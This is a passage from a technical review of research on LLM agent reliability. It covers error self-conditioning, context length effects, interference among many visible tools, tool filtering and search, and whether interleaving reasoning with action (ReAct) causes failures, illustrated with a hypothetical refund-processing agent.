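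The difference may be that these wrong attempts were at the same problem the model was solving. In the running-total task, the reasoning models never referred back to their old answers. An agent that retries a failed tool call is in a situation more like the one Cheng and colleagues tested. *Feedback That Backfires* (2026) reports that agents based on small models often repeat a call they have just seen fail, and finds that the recorded call itself acts as an example.

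Sinha and colleagues also looked for self-conditioning in annotated failures from three agent benchmarks, and estimate that something similar occurred in roughly 20% of failures on GAIA, 33% on WebShop and 48% on ALFWorld, the household game from the ReAct experiments. They based these estimates on descriptions of agents that kept repeating mistakes. An agent could also repeat mistakes because it couldn't find a better action, so the controlled experiment is much stronger evidence.

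### Why a cleaner history can do harm

If old errors cause new ones, hiding the old ones should help. Sinha and colleagues showed a model only its most recent turns, and it kept going for longer. They point out that this works because the model needs only the latest total and the next word. But the refund agent needs an instruction from the beginning of the transcript.

In other tasks, shortening the history made performance worse, so trimming the transcript has drawbacks as a remedy. Shubhra Mittal gave models the same operations over the same number of turns, but with a shortened history and a carried-over record of the current state. Their success rate fell faster as the number of steps grew than it did with the full history. Mittal concludes that the number of steps causes the decline, not the length of the history, but shortening the history also removed the models' earlier working,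 so the experiment did not isolate the effect of length. *Towards Reliable Context Compression for Long-Horizon Agents* (2026) found that agents passed fewer tasks as their context budget shrank, even though they could look up the lost information again.

A cleaner history can also mislead the agent about the state of the world. In *Cleaning an Agent's History Hurts When the World Still Holds the Error*, Pakhomov, Pang and colleagues (2026) paused agents at 319 points where the agents had saved a wrong value, such as the wrong venue in a weekly plan. They then had another model take over with the wrong value still saved, and scored that model by the share of the next few unfinished items it got right.

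Agents scored 66% when given a truthful note about the error and the correct value, compared with 51% when given an equally long note without useful information. When the researchers instead rewrote the history to show that the agent had already saved the correct value, the score fell to 44%, from 50% with the original history. The model could see the correct value in both cases, but in the rewritten history there appeared to be nothing left to fix. Many runs used up their 24-step limit, so part of the difference could reflect how quickly the models worked.

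An error in the transcript is therefore both a bad example and useful evidence. If the refund agent has paid the wrong account, deleting that call from the transcript removes the bad example, but the customer still doesn't have the money and the transcript no longer shows why.

### An MD5 hash in 196 tool calls

Pai and Xian (2026), in *Long-Horizon State Tracking in LLMs*, report a long run that looks like a counterexample to all this. They had gpt-oss-120b, an open model from OpenAI, compute an MD5 hash, a 32-character code calculated from a piece of text. The calculation starts with four numbers, *a*, *b*, *c* and *d*, and changes them over 64 rounds. In each round, the model makes three tool calls to get a new value *b*′, then rearranges the numbers itself:

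(*a*, *b*, *c*, *d*) ← (*d*, *b*′, *b*, *c*).

Two setup calls and two finishing calls bring the total to 196. The tools do the arithmetic, but the model has to pass the right numbers to each call in the right order. One wrong digit will almost certainly make the final code wrong.

On one provider's service, 34 runs produced a code, and 21 of those codes (62%) were correct. This result is consistent with the formula, which gives 14% when each step is 99% reliable and 62% when each step is about 99.75% reliable. Another 71 runs there never produced a code, because the model looped or stopped early or the run was an abandoned development test. Counting all 71 as failures would lower the success rate to 20%, which corresponds to about 99.2% reliability per step. So the experiment shows that a model can be reliable enough to complete a very long run, but it doesn't show that errors stop compounding.

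Success depended on keeping the model's own reasoning in its context from one call to the next. Without that reasoning, the model failed, usually within 12 to 24 calls. Putting the same words in its ordinary messages didn't help, so the model seems to need them in its reasoning channel. Reliable arithmetic also mattered. In a harder version, other copies of the model replaced the exact tools, and the harness took the majority answer from three attempts at each operation.

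Removing old reasoning may have protected the models from their earlier errors in the running-total task, but here it severely hurt performance. Perhaps old reasoning helps as long as it is mostly right, though neither experiment tests this.

The MD5 task also required little memory for goals. The model had one objective and repeated the same short loop, with each result leading directly to the next call. Some runs still ended early or skipped steps. One ended after 172 calls, and several jumped from round 39 to round 48. These failures resemble a missing refund record more than a miscopied number does.

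### Rules that weaken over many turns

In Gamage's long conversations, Mistral Large 3's compliance with a ban on bullet points fell from 73% at turn 5 to 20% at turn 25, although it still included a required incident number in every reply. Most of the other bans held up much better, and Gemma 4 31B almost never broke any of them.

This seems to conflict with *Did You Forget What I Asked?*, where bans were robust within a single response but the instruction to end with a set phrase was fragile. One interpretation is that a repeated act leaves examples in the transcript that the model can imitate, and each reply that includes the incident number adds another. Obeying a ban on bullet points leaves no visible example, but breaking it leaves a list that the next reply can imitate. Few examples can build up within a single response, and a closing phrase that is due only once has no earlier examples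 to support it.

Neither experiment tests this interpretation. Gamage considers a version of it but thinks the main cause is that the model pays less attention to the original rule as text accumulates. One Qwen 3.5 result fits the interpretation only partly. The model was supposed to end every reply with a fixed tag but did so less than half the time at every depth tested. It may have left out the tag early on and then copied the omission. If the interpretation is right, the refund record is especially easy to miss, because the transcript contains no earlier records to copy.

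### The effect of length alone

To test length alone, an experiment has to keep the relevant information the same and add irrelevant text. Du, Tian and colleagues (2025), in *Context Length Alone Hurts LLM Performance Despite Perfect Retrieval*, put filler between a problem and the question about it. With 30,000 tokens of input, Llama-3.1-8B could still recite the relevant text exactly for 970 of 1,000 multiple-choice problems, but its accuracy fell by 24.2%. Accuracy also fell when the filler was blank space, and even when the researchers hid the filler from the model completely but kept the distance between the problem and the question. GPT-4o, a stronger model, lost only one point on the multiple-choice problems with 30,000 tokens of blank space.

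Liu (2026) argues in *Length Is Cheap, Competition Is Not* that hiding the filler is not a fair test of length. Liu gave small models a sentence stating a secret code for something, such as a river, and asked for the code at the end. With 32,000 tokens of visible neutral filler, such as random words, Qwen2.5-1.5B answered correctly 96% to 99% of the time. When Liu hid the same filler, accuracy dropped to about 50%, perhaps because hiding it leaves gaps in the position numbering that the model never saw in training. Blank space may also be misleading, since about 4,000 tokens of it lowered the same model's accuracy on multiple-choice questions from 59% to 36%, while neutral text lowered it by less than two points.

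Competing statements did far more damage. When the filler consisted of similar sentences about secret codes, some of which gave the river a different code, accuracy fell to between 11% and 21%. Liu explains this with the formula for attention, the mechanism by which a model weighs the parts of its input. The relevant sentence gets the share

*a*\* = exp(*s*\*) / (exp(*s*\*) + Σ exp(*s*ⱼ)),

where *s*\* is the score for that sentence and the *s*ⱼ are the scores for everything else. Suppose the sentence has a weight, exp(*s*\*), of 100, and 1,000 irrelevant tokens have a weight of 0.01 each. The sentence gets 100/110, or 91%, of the attention. Adding one rival with a weight of 100 reduces its share to 48%.

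Across five models, a measure based on this share explained 35% to 58% of the variation in how much performance fell, while length explained 2% to 8%. This is only a correlation, since Liu didn't change the attention directly. The models in this part of the study had at most 3 billion parameters and only had to look up a fact. Still, the result is a reason to doubt that length alone explains *TriggerBench*'s lower scores in longer conversations, which also contain more talk.

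Other tasks in the context can distract a model from the one it should be doing. Zhang, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Positional Failures in Long-Context LLMs*, placed a maths problem among other maths problems. When the target problem came last, all nine models solved at least 86% of the problems, even after about 60,000 tokens of other problems with worked solutions. When it was in the middle, MiMo-v2-Flash solved only 8%. Among the five older models, 76% of the wrong answers matched the answer to a surrounding problem when the target was in the middle, compared with 22% when it was last.

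Three of the four newer models handled the worked solutions well, but all four lost 16 to 56 points of accuracy when the surrounding problems were unanswered. Repeating the target problem at the end brought every model back to within four points of its usual accuracy at 8,000 tokens, so the models could still solve it.

Even text that doesn't compete with the task can change how a model reasons. Rodionov, Garipov and Yakushev (2026), in *Reasoning Shift*, put long passages of Shakespeare before olympiad maths problems. gpt-oss-120b then wrote about half as much reasoning, and its accuracy fell from 73.8% to 64.0%. Gemini 3 Flash's accuracy fell less, from 82.8% to 80.3%. On easier problems, Qwen3-32B shortened its reasoning mainly after it had found a first answer, when it would normally check its work.

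Rodionov and colleagues tested this by taking nearly finished pieces of reasoning, removing the last 64 tokens and having the model write 64 new ones. The model ended its reasoning within those tokens 21% of the time when the prompt contained only the problem, and 46% of the time when it also contained 16,000 tokens of irrelevant text. If a long transcript makes the refund agent check less before it stops, the agent could leave out a second deliverable, the record, even though the instruction is easy to find. The experiment used maths problems rather than agents, so the connection is only plausible.

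The evidence from tests that isolate length in agents is much weaker. *State Representation Shapes Long-Horizon Agent Learning and Transfer* (2026) added meaningless padding before 80 decisions. Accuracy was 100% without padding and 96.25% with about 1,200 tokens of it, a difference of three decisions that could easily be chance.

In *LOCA-bench*, Zeng, Huang and He (2026) found a much larger drop with ReAct agents. They kept each request the same, such as collecting exam details in a spreadsheet, but added information to the agent's environment. Claude Opus 4.5 succeeded 96.0% of the time with 8,000 tokens of information and 14.7% with 256,000. But the relevant information grew too, since more courses can mean more exams to find, and the largest environments exceeded the model's context limit. Beyond 96,000 tokens, most agents stopped making more tool calls even though there was more to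 read, so they may have stopped too soon rather than lost track of the request.

*ProgramDistill* (2026) separates length from difficulty somewhat better. It tested nine models on coding tasks that required increasingly deep chains of dependent repairs. The average score fell from 83.4% on the shallowest tasks to 23.1% on the deepest, while the typical input at each step grew from 47,500 to 107,500 tokens. Most of that growth came in the first half of the depth range, but scores kept falling afterwards. Scores also fell with depth among runs with inputs of similar length, so longer inputs can't explain the whole drop.

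## What happens when many tools are visible at once

Like earlier steps, tool descriptions can add irrelevant text to a transcript. They are there from the start, and a run may need only a few of them. Each one also describes something the agent could do next. Tool-level interference means errors caused by the presence of tools that the current step does not need. FlowBench is a weak test of it because Liu and colleagues counted only how often agents mixed two kinds of tool. Experiments that vary which tools the model can see provide better evidence.

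### What tool descriptions cost

*How Many Tools Should an LLM Agent See?* (Repantis, Gawde and colleagues, 2026) puts a typical tool description at about 200 tokens, but many are much longer. In an example from *The 99% Success Paradox* (2026), 58 tools took up about 55,000 tokens, or nearly 950 each.

Li, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Scalable LLM Agent Tool Access in the Cloud*, measured token use by an agent that manages virtual networks on Alibaba Cloud. With 60 tools visible, each step used about 27,000 tokens on GPT-5.2 and 93,000 on Claude Opus 4.5. A typical task took about ten steps, so Claude received more than 900,000 tokens per task. The estimated bill was still only about a dollar, because providers charge less for text they have recently processed.

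Even when repeating a tool list is cheap, the list still takes up space in the context window. Claude Opus 4.5 could fit at most 125 of Alibaba's tools into its window, but a single security product has 921. Long lists also slow agents down. An agent took 56 seconds on average to make its call when choosing from 372 tools, and 6 seconds when choosing from 15.

Agents see so many tools partly because of the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard that lets developers publish sets of tools for any agent to use. Developers usually don't design these sets to work together. *Tool-space interference in the MCP era* (Microsoft Research, 2025) uses the term "tool-space interference" for cases where tools that are reasonable separately make an agent less effective together. The term is broader than tool-level interference because it includes higher costs and longer runs as well as errors.

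The Microsoft researchers examined 1,470 MCP servers, the programs that supply these sets of tools. Most offered four tools or fewer, but the largest offered 256. They found 775 tools that shared a name with another tool, and 32 servers had a tool called "search". Easterbrook and Payne point out in *Tool-space Interference* that exact duplicates are easy to notice because model providers reject requests that contain them. But providers accept near-duplicates such as "web_search" and "google_search", so the model has to tell them apart.

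Overlapping tools can also make an agent lose track of the state of its work. Microsoft's example is a coding agent that can use GitHub through a browser, a command line or an MCP server. If the agent switches to another version of the code in the browser, the command line stays on the old one. The survey did not measure how often such overlaps make agents fail.

### Four errors in the refund shop

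Suppose the refund shop adds several of these sets, so that its agent sees 100 tools instead of four. The agent could now go wrong with order 4417 in at least four ways:

- It picks a similar but wrong tool, for example one that issues store credit. The call succeeds, so the agent may not notice that the customer wanted the money back.
- It uses a right tool too early, filing the record before the refund has gone through.
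- It fills in wrong arguments, such as the expired card or a refund of $600 instead of $60.
- It calls no tool at all and writes a message to the customer instead.

The last error is especially damaging in a standard loop because it ends the run. If the missing call is to the record tool, the result looks exactly like forgetting an objective.

Li and colleagues found that agents made this error more often as they saw more tools. The share of runs without any tool call rose from 8% to 19%, and the agents also chose more unsuitable tools and produced more malformed calls. A similar rise at the record step would leave more refunds unrecorded, even if agents had no difficulty serving two objectives. But adding tools also lengthens the text, and irrelevant text alone can make a model stop reasoning sooner, as it did in the experiments that put Shakespeare before maths problems. The added text,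 rather than the number of tools, may therefore explain the increase in errors.

### Number, length and similarity

Adding tools gives the model more options and more text to read, and makes it more likely that two tools resemble each other. Many experiments change all three together. Li and colleagues, for instance, had Qwen3.6-plus choose from increasingly long lists of tools from the public benchmark ToolBench. Its accuracy fell from 92.4% with 15 tools to 78.2% with 640, but any of the three changes could be responsible.

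*Mem2ActBench* (2026) separates the effect of similar tools from the effect of more tools. The model had to pick the right tool from a list that also contained either random tools or the tools with descriptions closest to the right tool's. With only the right tool in view, it chose correctly 94.5% of the time. Adding four random tools barely changed this (93.5%), but adding one similar tool reduced it to 78.0%, and adding four similar tools reduced it to 69.8%.

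Length can't explain this difference, because five descriptions are a short text in either case. In the test sets built for *SLCA-GRPO* (2026), lists with similar tools even tended to be shorter than random lists with the same number of tools.

Similar tools also seemed to make the model worse at filling in arguments. When the model tested in *Mem2ActBench* chose the right tool, it scored 29.9 out of 100 on arguments with only that tool in view, 28.3 with four random tools added and 22.6 with four similar ones added. The comparison is a little uncertain because the model chose correctly on different questions in each case. Even with only the right tool in view, the model got the tool and every argument right 18% of the time, so most of its failures would remain if the developer hid every unnecessary tool.

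The number of tools seems to matter less, at least in lists of moderate length. When Li and colleagues expanded a list of the most relevant tools from 15 to 50, the model's accuracy at choosing the right one fell only from 82.9% to 81.0%. The added tools were less relevant, so they were probably easier to rule out. With hundreds of tools, the length of the text may itself become a problem. A cleaner test would replace the unneeded descriptions with neutral text of the same length. If agents still stopped calling tools, the cause would be the length of the text.

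In *ToolMATH* (2026), a benchmark of maths problems that require chains of tool calls, accuracy fell mainly as the number of steps grew, even when all the right tools were available. The fall was steeper when the unneeded tools were similar to the right ones.

### How many tools to show

A developer can show the model a short list of the most relevant tools, but the right one may not be on it. Repantis and colleagues measure how good such a list is by comparing it with chance. If *K* of *N* tools are on the list and one tool is right, a random list contains the right one with probability *K*/*N*. Their score is

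*B* = log₂(*P*_obs / *P*_rand),

where *P*_obs is how often the list really contains the right tool and *P*_rand is the chance rate. In one experiment, a ranking based on shared words put the right tool among the top five of 370 for 84.2% of requests. A random list would do so 1.35% of the time, so the ranking is about 62 times better than chance and scores 6.0 bits.

Repantis and colleagues used this score to train a small program that decides how many tools to show for each request. They then had Claude Sonnet 4.6 choose one tool from each list.

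| Tools shown | Right tool on the list | Right choice when it was there | Right choice overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 65.0% | 100.0% | 65.0% |
| 2.2 on average | 76.9% | 93.1% | 71.7% |
| 5 | 84.2% | 87.1% | 73.3% |

They emphasise the third column, where the shorter lists beat the fixed five by six points, but the fixed five did better overall by two of the 120 requests.

The six-point gap also exaggerates how much the shorter lists helped Claude choose. For 23 of the requests, the right tool ranked between second and fifth. Claude chose correctly on 14 of these with five tools, compared with about 11 with the shorter lists. The shorter lists often left out the right tool on these harder requests, and the third column excludes requests where that happened. On the 78 requests where the right tool ranked first, Claude made only one more correct choice with the shorter lists.

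Still, with five tools in view, Claude chose correctly on only 61% of the harder requests, and five descriptions are far too little text to overload it. Similarity between tools is again a more likely cause, although the right tool's lower position on the list may have contributed. Some of the choices counted as wrong might have worked, because the 370 tools included both "calc_area_triangle" and "calculate_triangle_area".

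The score is not a good guide to how many tools to show, because a list of one tool scores 7.9 bits by the same formula, the highest of the three, but led to the fewest correct choices. Li and colleagues instead multiplied the chance that the right tool was on the list by the chance that the model then chose it. With 3,616 tools to draw from, the result was 75.7% for lists of five, 81.4% for lists of 15 and about 80% for lists of 50. The best length depends on the ranking, since a poor ranking needs a longer list to include the right tool.

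### Relevant tools and needed tools

Short lists usually contain the tools whose descriptions best match the request, but some of those tools may be useless at the current step. For example, the request "Refund order 4417 and file a record" matches the record tool very well, but the agent shouldn't use that tool until the refund has gone through. The agent needs the look-up tool first, even though it may match the request less well.

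Suresh Babu and Iyer (2026), in *ToolChoiceConfusion*, tested a filter based on what each step requires. Each tool has a set *R* of information it requires and a set *E* of information it produces. The agent can use a tool when *R* ⊆ *s*, where *s* is the information it has so far, and the call then adds *E* to *s*. The filter finds the shortest chain of tools that leads to the goal, shows the model only the first tool in it, and repeats this after each call.

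In the refund shop, the agent starts with an order number, so the filter shows the look-up tool. The look-up returns the amount and payment method that the refund tool requires, and the refund returns the confirmation that the record tool requires. The agent can't file the record early because the record tool isn't visible until the refund goes through.

Suresh Babu and Iyer compared six ways of showing 100 tools to four models on 102 office tasks, in 2,448 runs. In the table, a wrong call is any call that differs from the one intended sequence.

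| What the model saw | Tools per step | Success | Wrong calls per task | Tokens per task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Every tool | 100 | 83% | 1.25 | 24,569 |
| Five best keyword matches | 5 | 61% | 2.36 | 4,407 |
| Ten best keyword matches | 10 | 72% | 1.93 | 5,039 |
| Every tool it could use now | 5.7 | 65% | 1.98 | 4,354 |
| Every tool in the shortest chain | 1.9 | 99% | 0.03 | 2,555 |
| Only the next tool in the chain | 1 | 99% | 0.01 | 2,405 |

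Keyword lists did worse than showing every tool, possibly because they left out the right one. That can't explain the fourth row, where the list contained every tool the agent could use at that moment and so always included the next one in the chain. With about six tools in view, including the right one, the models still did worse than with 100. Cutting the number of tools therefore doesn't help if the wrong ones remain.

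Hiding the tools for later steps may also remove a clue about what to do first. One task was to move a dentist's appointment to 4 PM, which requires finding the appointment and then updating it. A model that can see the update tool can work out that it must first find the appointment. If the update tool is hidden, the model may see creating a new appointment as the closest way to do what the user asked.

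The 99% in the last row is less impressive than it looks because the filter did most of the planning before the model acted. The filter had the exact goal and a correct list of what every tool required and produced, and the model had only one tool to choose from. The average gain over showing every tool also came mostly from one weak model, Claude 3.5 Haiku, whose success rate rose from 48% to 94%. Claude Sonnet 4 and Amazon's Nova 2 Lite completed every task even with all 100 tools visible.

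The fifth row is more informative about using tools too early. The models could see tools for later steps, much as the refund agent can see the record tool, but they almost never made a wrong call. Even with all 100 tools in view, they sent, changed or deleted something too early only about three times per 100 tasks. On this evidence, seeing a later tool is not enough to make a model use it early. However, at every step the models received an updated list of what they had so far, which an ordinary agent has to work out from its transcript.

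A strict filter would fail the refund shop when the card has expired. The shortest chain works only if the refund tool does, yet the agent would see only that tool and could not look for another payment method. Suresh Babu and Iyer suggest adding fallback tools when a call fails. They also warn that tasks with several objectives may need a more flexible description of the goal. If the shop's goal covers only the refund, the filter stops offering tools once the refund goes through, and the agent cannot file the record.

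### When extra tools help

Larger models can do better when they also see tools they don't strictly need. In *InData*, K, Thirukovalluru and colleagues (2025) had models answer questions about data files using tools for operations such as filtering rows or calculating a mean. The models saw either all 100 tools or only the "sufficient" ones, those used in one verified solution to the question. Easy questions were meant to take up to three tool calls and hard ones at least ten. The table shows the percentage of correct answers.

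| Model | Easy, sufficient tools | Easy, all tools | Hard, sufficient tools | Hard, all tools |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-120b | 92.0 | 98.3 | 79.2 | 79.4 |
| gpt-oss-20b | 92.5 | 97.3 | 64.1 | 68.7 |
| Qwen3-Next-80B | 90.1 | 94.5 | 70.4 | 77.7 |
| Qwen3-30B | 87.6 | 93.7 | 59.2 | 58.7 |
| xLAM-3B | 56.0 | 46.1 | 4.6 | 1.9 |
| xLAM-1B | 42.8 | 11.1 | 0.5 | 0.0 |

The four larger models scored 4 to 6 points higher on easy questions with all the tools. On hard questions, two of them improved and the other two barely changed. The small models did much worse with all the tools, although some could barely answer the hard questions in either condition.

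K and colleagues suggest that larger models can cope with the longer list and benefit from the flexibility. A set of tools that is enough for one solution may be awkward for another. For example, if the first solution never needed to list a file's columns, a model that gets a column's name wrong has no tool for checking it. Similarly, in the refund shop, three tools are enough when the card works but not when it has expired.

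The comparison slightly favours the full set, because K and colleagues used only questions that gpt-oss-120b or Qwen3-Next-80B had already solved with all the tools and some hints. But gpt-oss-20b was not used to select the questions, and it still gained about 5 points at every level of difficulty, so the selection is unlikely to explain the whole result.

The findings of *InData* and *ToolChoiceConfusion* are compatible because the two papers used different kinds of tasks. Each task in *ToolChoiceConfusion* had one intended sequence, so an extra tool could only distract the model or make no difference. The questions in *InData* often have several solutions, and an extra tool may offer an easier one or a way to recover from a mistake. Extra tools are most likely to help when a model is strong enough to ignore the ones it doesn't need and when the developer can't predict what will go wrong.

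### Searching for tools on demand

Many developers now let the agent search for tools during a run instead of showing it all of them. *Tool Recommendation for Multi-Step Agents* (2026) cites search features from Anthropic and AgentCore, Amazon's agent platform. In the Alibaba system, the agent describes what it needs and a search tool returns the best matches. With 3,616 tools, the right one was among the top 15 for 98.2% of requests, and the model chose it 81.6% of the time overall.

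Matching by relevance can work well when a request needs a single tool. In *Semantic Tool Discovery for Large Language Models* (2026), the best match out of 121 tools was the right one 92.1% of the time. It works much less well when one tool depends on others. Creating a load balancer on Alibaba Cloud, for instance, typically requires creating a network and a virtual switch first, but a search for "load balancer" may find neither. Li and colleagues found that a single search of 3,616 tools returned all the prerequisites for only 24.5% of requests. Letting the model search repeatedly raised this to 56.1%, but the model never found the full set for chains of five or more tools.

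Li and colleagues solved this by working out in advance which tools need the output of others. The search then returned every prerequisite for every request, although this doesn't measure whether the agent finished the job. *Lookahead-R* (2026) also treats the search for tools as a planning problem, on the grounds that similar wording doesn't reliably predict what will work.

A large library can make searching harder even when the model sees only a few tools. In *Beyond Static Tools*, Lu, Kong and colleagues (2026) gave agents the three best matches for each part of a science problem, from libraries of 100, 250 or 500 tools. The smallest library gave the highest accuracy in eight of 12 combinations of model and subject, and the largest did so in three. Lu and colleagues call this "tool overload" and attribute it partly to the cognitive load of telling similar tools apart. But a larger library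 didn't give the model more options to weigh, because it always saw three tools for each part. A larger library could still make those three more similar or leave out the right one.

Searching also takes up space in the transcript, especially when the agent tries several tools before finding a useful one. *Explore Separately, Adopt Selectively* (October 2026) describes agents that try out tools in separate branches before adopting what they find. The method helps less when a task needs results from all the candidate tools. It also suits look-ups better than refunds, because trying out a refund tool in a branch moves real money.

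Li and colleagues report that when the tool list changes during a run, agents sometimes call a tool they remember from an earlier task but can no longer use. They suggest having one agent keep the plan while short-lived helpers receive only the current tools and make the calls.

Tool search may also make it easier for an agent to forget an objective. When the record tool is always visible, its description keeps reminding the agent that the shop keeps records. FlowBench's graph tools may have reminded agents about the graph in the same way. An agent that has to search for the record tool must first remember to file a record. The search experiments would miss this kind of failure because they measure whether agents can find a tool once they have a request for it.

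## Does interleaving reasoning with action cause the failures?

Limiting the tools shown to a model doesn't change the ReAct cycle of thought, call and result, which some researchers blame for the failures. Wang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Reducing Cognitive Overhead in Tool Use via Multi-Small-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, argue that a single model suffers from "cognitive-load interference" when it has to interleave reasoning with detailed tool operations. Molinari and Ciravegna (2026), in *Reason-Plan-ReAct*, similarly write that a model that handles both planning and tool calls "faces a severe cognitive load". If they are right, the refund agent may omit its record because it must keep switching between thinking and acting.

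The argument that interleaving causes the failures has two premises. The first is that interleaved agents do worse than agents that plan first or work in stages. The second is that reasoning and tool use compete within a single model, so doing both makes the model worse at each. Whether either premise holds depends on what "interleaving" means.

### Three kinds of interleaving

An agent can alternate reasoning with tool calls, as every ReAct agent does. It can alternate between two deliverables, for example by adding a line to the refund record after each payment step. It can also switch between two visible sets of tools, such as the payment tools and the record tool. The four designs in the FlowBench experiment combine these kinds of alternation differently.

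| Design | Reasoning and tool calls | The two deliverables | The two sets of tools |
|---|---|---|---|
| ReAct | Alternate | Same run | Both in view |
| Plan-and-execute | Plan comes first | Same run | Both in view |
| Staged ReAct | Alternate | Separate phases | One in view at a time |
| Staged plan-first | Plan comes first in each phase | Separate phases | One in view at a time |

Staged ReAct splits the deliverables and tools across separate phases, but the agent still alternates thoughts and tool calls within each phase. It had higher joint success than ordinary ReAct with all five models, so the gain didn't come from ending that alternation. Plan-and-execute at least partly ends the alternation, but with the Qwen models it mostly led to fewer missing graphs and more missing executions.

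FlowBench is only one benchmark, and its second deliverable is unusual. Other researchers have compared ReAct with planning agents on more ordinary tasks.

### A planner above a ReAct agent

Molinari and Ciravegna split the agent into a planner and an executor. The planner breaks the user's question into smaller ones and passes them to the executor one at a time. The executor answers each with tools and returns only the result, and the planner then decides what to ask next. When a tool returns a large table, the executor sees the first 100 tokens and can analyse the rest with Python.

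The researchers tested this design on ToolQA, a benchmark of questions about data such as flights, Airbnb listings and machine-learning papers. The table shows average accuracy over four open models, two gpt-oss and two Qwen3. For some sets of questions, the prompt included worked examples from the same kind of data.

| Questions | Worked examples | ReAct | Planner and executor |
|---|---|---|---|
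| Yelp, easy | No | 63% | 52% |
| SciREX, easy | Yes | 9% | 7% |
| Flight, easy | Yes | 47% | 34% |
| Airbnb, easy | No | 61% | 69% |
| Coffee, easy | Yes | 55% | 66% |
| Yelp, hard | Yes | 40% | 25% |
| SciREX, hard | No | 13% | 19% |
| Flight, hard | Yes | 13% | 10% |
| Airbnb, hard | No | 22% | 26% |
| Coffee, hard | No | 8% | 27% |

Molinari and Ciravegna conclude that ReAct suits easy tasks and separate planning suits hard ones, but the evidence for this is weak. ReAct won three of the five easy sets and lost three of the five hard ones. On the hard sets, the planner design averaged 21% and ReAct 19%. Without the Coffee questions, ReAct would have led by 22% to 20%.

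Whether a set had worked examples predicts the winner better than its difficulty does. ReAct won four of the five sets with examples, and the planner design won four of the five without them. The paper's plausible explanation is that a ReAct agent learns from examples of whole tasks, while the executor only needs an example of each tool operation, which it can reuse on any kind of data.

The designs also had different step limits. ReAct could take 20 steps, while the planner could ask ten questions and the executor could take ten steps on each, for up to 100 in total. To check whether this mattered, Molinari and Ciravegna reran ReAct with a limit of 100 steps on the questions where it had run out of steps but the planner design had succeeded. They used gpt-oss-20b, the model that had run out of steps most often with ReAct. Accuracy rose by an average of only 4.8%. On the easy sets it rose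 from about 9% to 13%, still far below the planner design's 27%.

So the step limit probably explains only a small part of the gap with this model. But the rerun was somewhat biased against ReAct, because it left out questions that the planner design had failed and that ReAct might have solved with more steps.

Even if the planner design clearly performed better, that would be little evidence about whether interleaving causes the failures, because the design interleaves reasoning with action at two levels instead of one. The executor is a ReAct agent, and the planner also reasons, sends a request, reads the result and reasons again. The design does keep failed calls and long tables out of the planner's context. If that improved performance, it would be consistent with the experiments in which competing text made models worse, and the explanation wouldn't require any conflict between reasoning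 and acting.

### Robots in a changed house

*Evaluating Long-Horizon Robot Planning under Uncertainty* (Muriki, Aravindan and colleagues, October 2026) is harder to reconcile with the first premise. The researchers had simulated robots do seven household jobs, such as fetching water or preparing a package. They varied what the robots remembered about the house, and they hid, removed or replaced some of the objects the robots needed.

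The ReAct robot chose each action after seeing the result of the previous one. The second design, VLM-TAMP, had a model write subgoals, which a conventional planning program turned into sequences of actions. The third, Tru-POMDP, kept a weighted list of guesses about where things were and searched through possible actions before choosing one. All three used GPT-5.6 Luna and the same set of robot skills. Each design ran five times in each of 90 situations, for a total of 450 runs.

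| | ReAct | VLM-TAMP | Tru-POMDP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Runs that met every requirement | 45% | 32% | 33% |
| Average share of requirements met | 72% | 51% | 56% |
| Runs with a missing action | 20% | 33% | 24% |
| Runs with an object never put in place | 13% | 35% | 30% |
| Runs with an object put in the wrong place | 29% | 27% | 11% |

ReAct, the most interleaved design, did best. It also had fewer missing actions and fewer objects that never reached their destination, which are the robot's nearest equivalents of a missing refund record. VLM-TAMP sometimes stopped at the end of its action sequence with parts of the job still undone. Evidently a plan can cause omissions too, if the agent assumes the job is done once it has carried out the plan.

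However, ReAct's score for completing tasks efficiently fell more than either rival's, by 18.8 points when objects were hidden in closed places and by 14.0 points when they were missing. In some failed runs, it kept returning to places it had already searched. A robot that observes the result of each action can find out that a cupboard is empty, but it still needs a way to decide when to stop searching.

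The size of ReAct's lead may be partly due to the versions tested. Muriki and colleagues adapted all three designs to a new simulator, and Tru-POMDP built its hypotheses from text descriptions, while ReAct also received images. Tru-POMDP failed in 18% of its runs because it had no hypothesis to work with, which may be a fault of the adaptation rather than of planning. Better versions of the planners might close the gap, but if the first premise is right, ReAct should have been behind.

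### What the agent thinks about

*SGG-ReflAct* (Jung and Jung, 2026) compares designs that differ mainly in what the agent writes before it acts. The Plan-and-Act agent wrote a plan in its first thought and then followed it. The ReflAct agent compared its current situation with the final goal before every action. The agent in the paper's own design, also called SGG-ReflAct, first wrote four sub-goals. Before every action, it named the sub-goal it was working on and compared its current situation with that sub-goal.

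They tested the designs on ALFWorld, the household game from the original ReAct experiments, and on ScienceWorld, a text game of school science experiments. The table shows success rates for the largest and smallest of their three models.

| Design | ALFWorld, GPT-4o | ALFWorld, Llama-3.1-8B | ScienceWorld, GPT-4o | ScienceWorld, Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReAct | 80.6% | 29.9% | 59.2% | 18.5% |
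| Plan-and-Act | 81.3% | 29.9% | 54.0% | 11.8% |
| ReflAct | 89.6% | 35.8% | 55.5% | 25.6% |
| SGG-ReflAct | 90.3% | 50.7% | 64.0% | 33.6% |

Plan-and-Act, which plans before acting, did not beat ReAct overall. In nine comparisons, covering three models on three benchmarks (the third is a set of 20 text adventures), ReAct won four, Plan-and-Act won two, and they tied in three. SGG-ReflAct, which alternates reasoning with action at every step, beat both in all nine.

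A further test measured the effect of having a plan separately from the effect of using it. With Llama on ScienceWorld, adding the four sub-goals to a ReflAct agent's context raised its success rate by 1.9 points. Telling the agent to compare its situation with the current sub-goal, instead of the final goal, raised it by another 6.1 points. The gains equal about 4 and 13 of the 211 episodes, so the smaller one could easily be chance. Still, they suggest that a plan helps more when the agent keeps referring to it between actions, which supports interleaving.

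The ranking of these designs can change with newer models. Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) ran several of the same designs with DeepSeek-V4-flash in *MetaAct*. On ALFWorld, ReAct succeeded in 85% of games and ReflAct in 72%, the reverse of the order Jung and Jung found. AdaPlanner, which makes a plan and revises it during the run, succeeded in 25%.

Zhao and colleagues also tested an agent that acted without writing any thoughts, and its results are the strongest evidence here against ReAct.

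| Benchmark | Success without thoughts | Success with ReAct |
|---|---|---|
| ALFWorld | 80% | 85% |
| TextCraft | 62% | 67% |
| ScienceWorld | 17% | 5% |
| WebShop | 18% | 12% |

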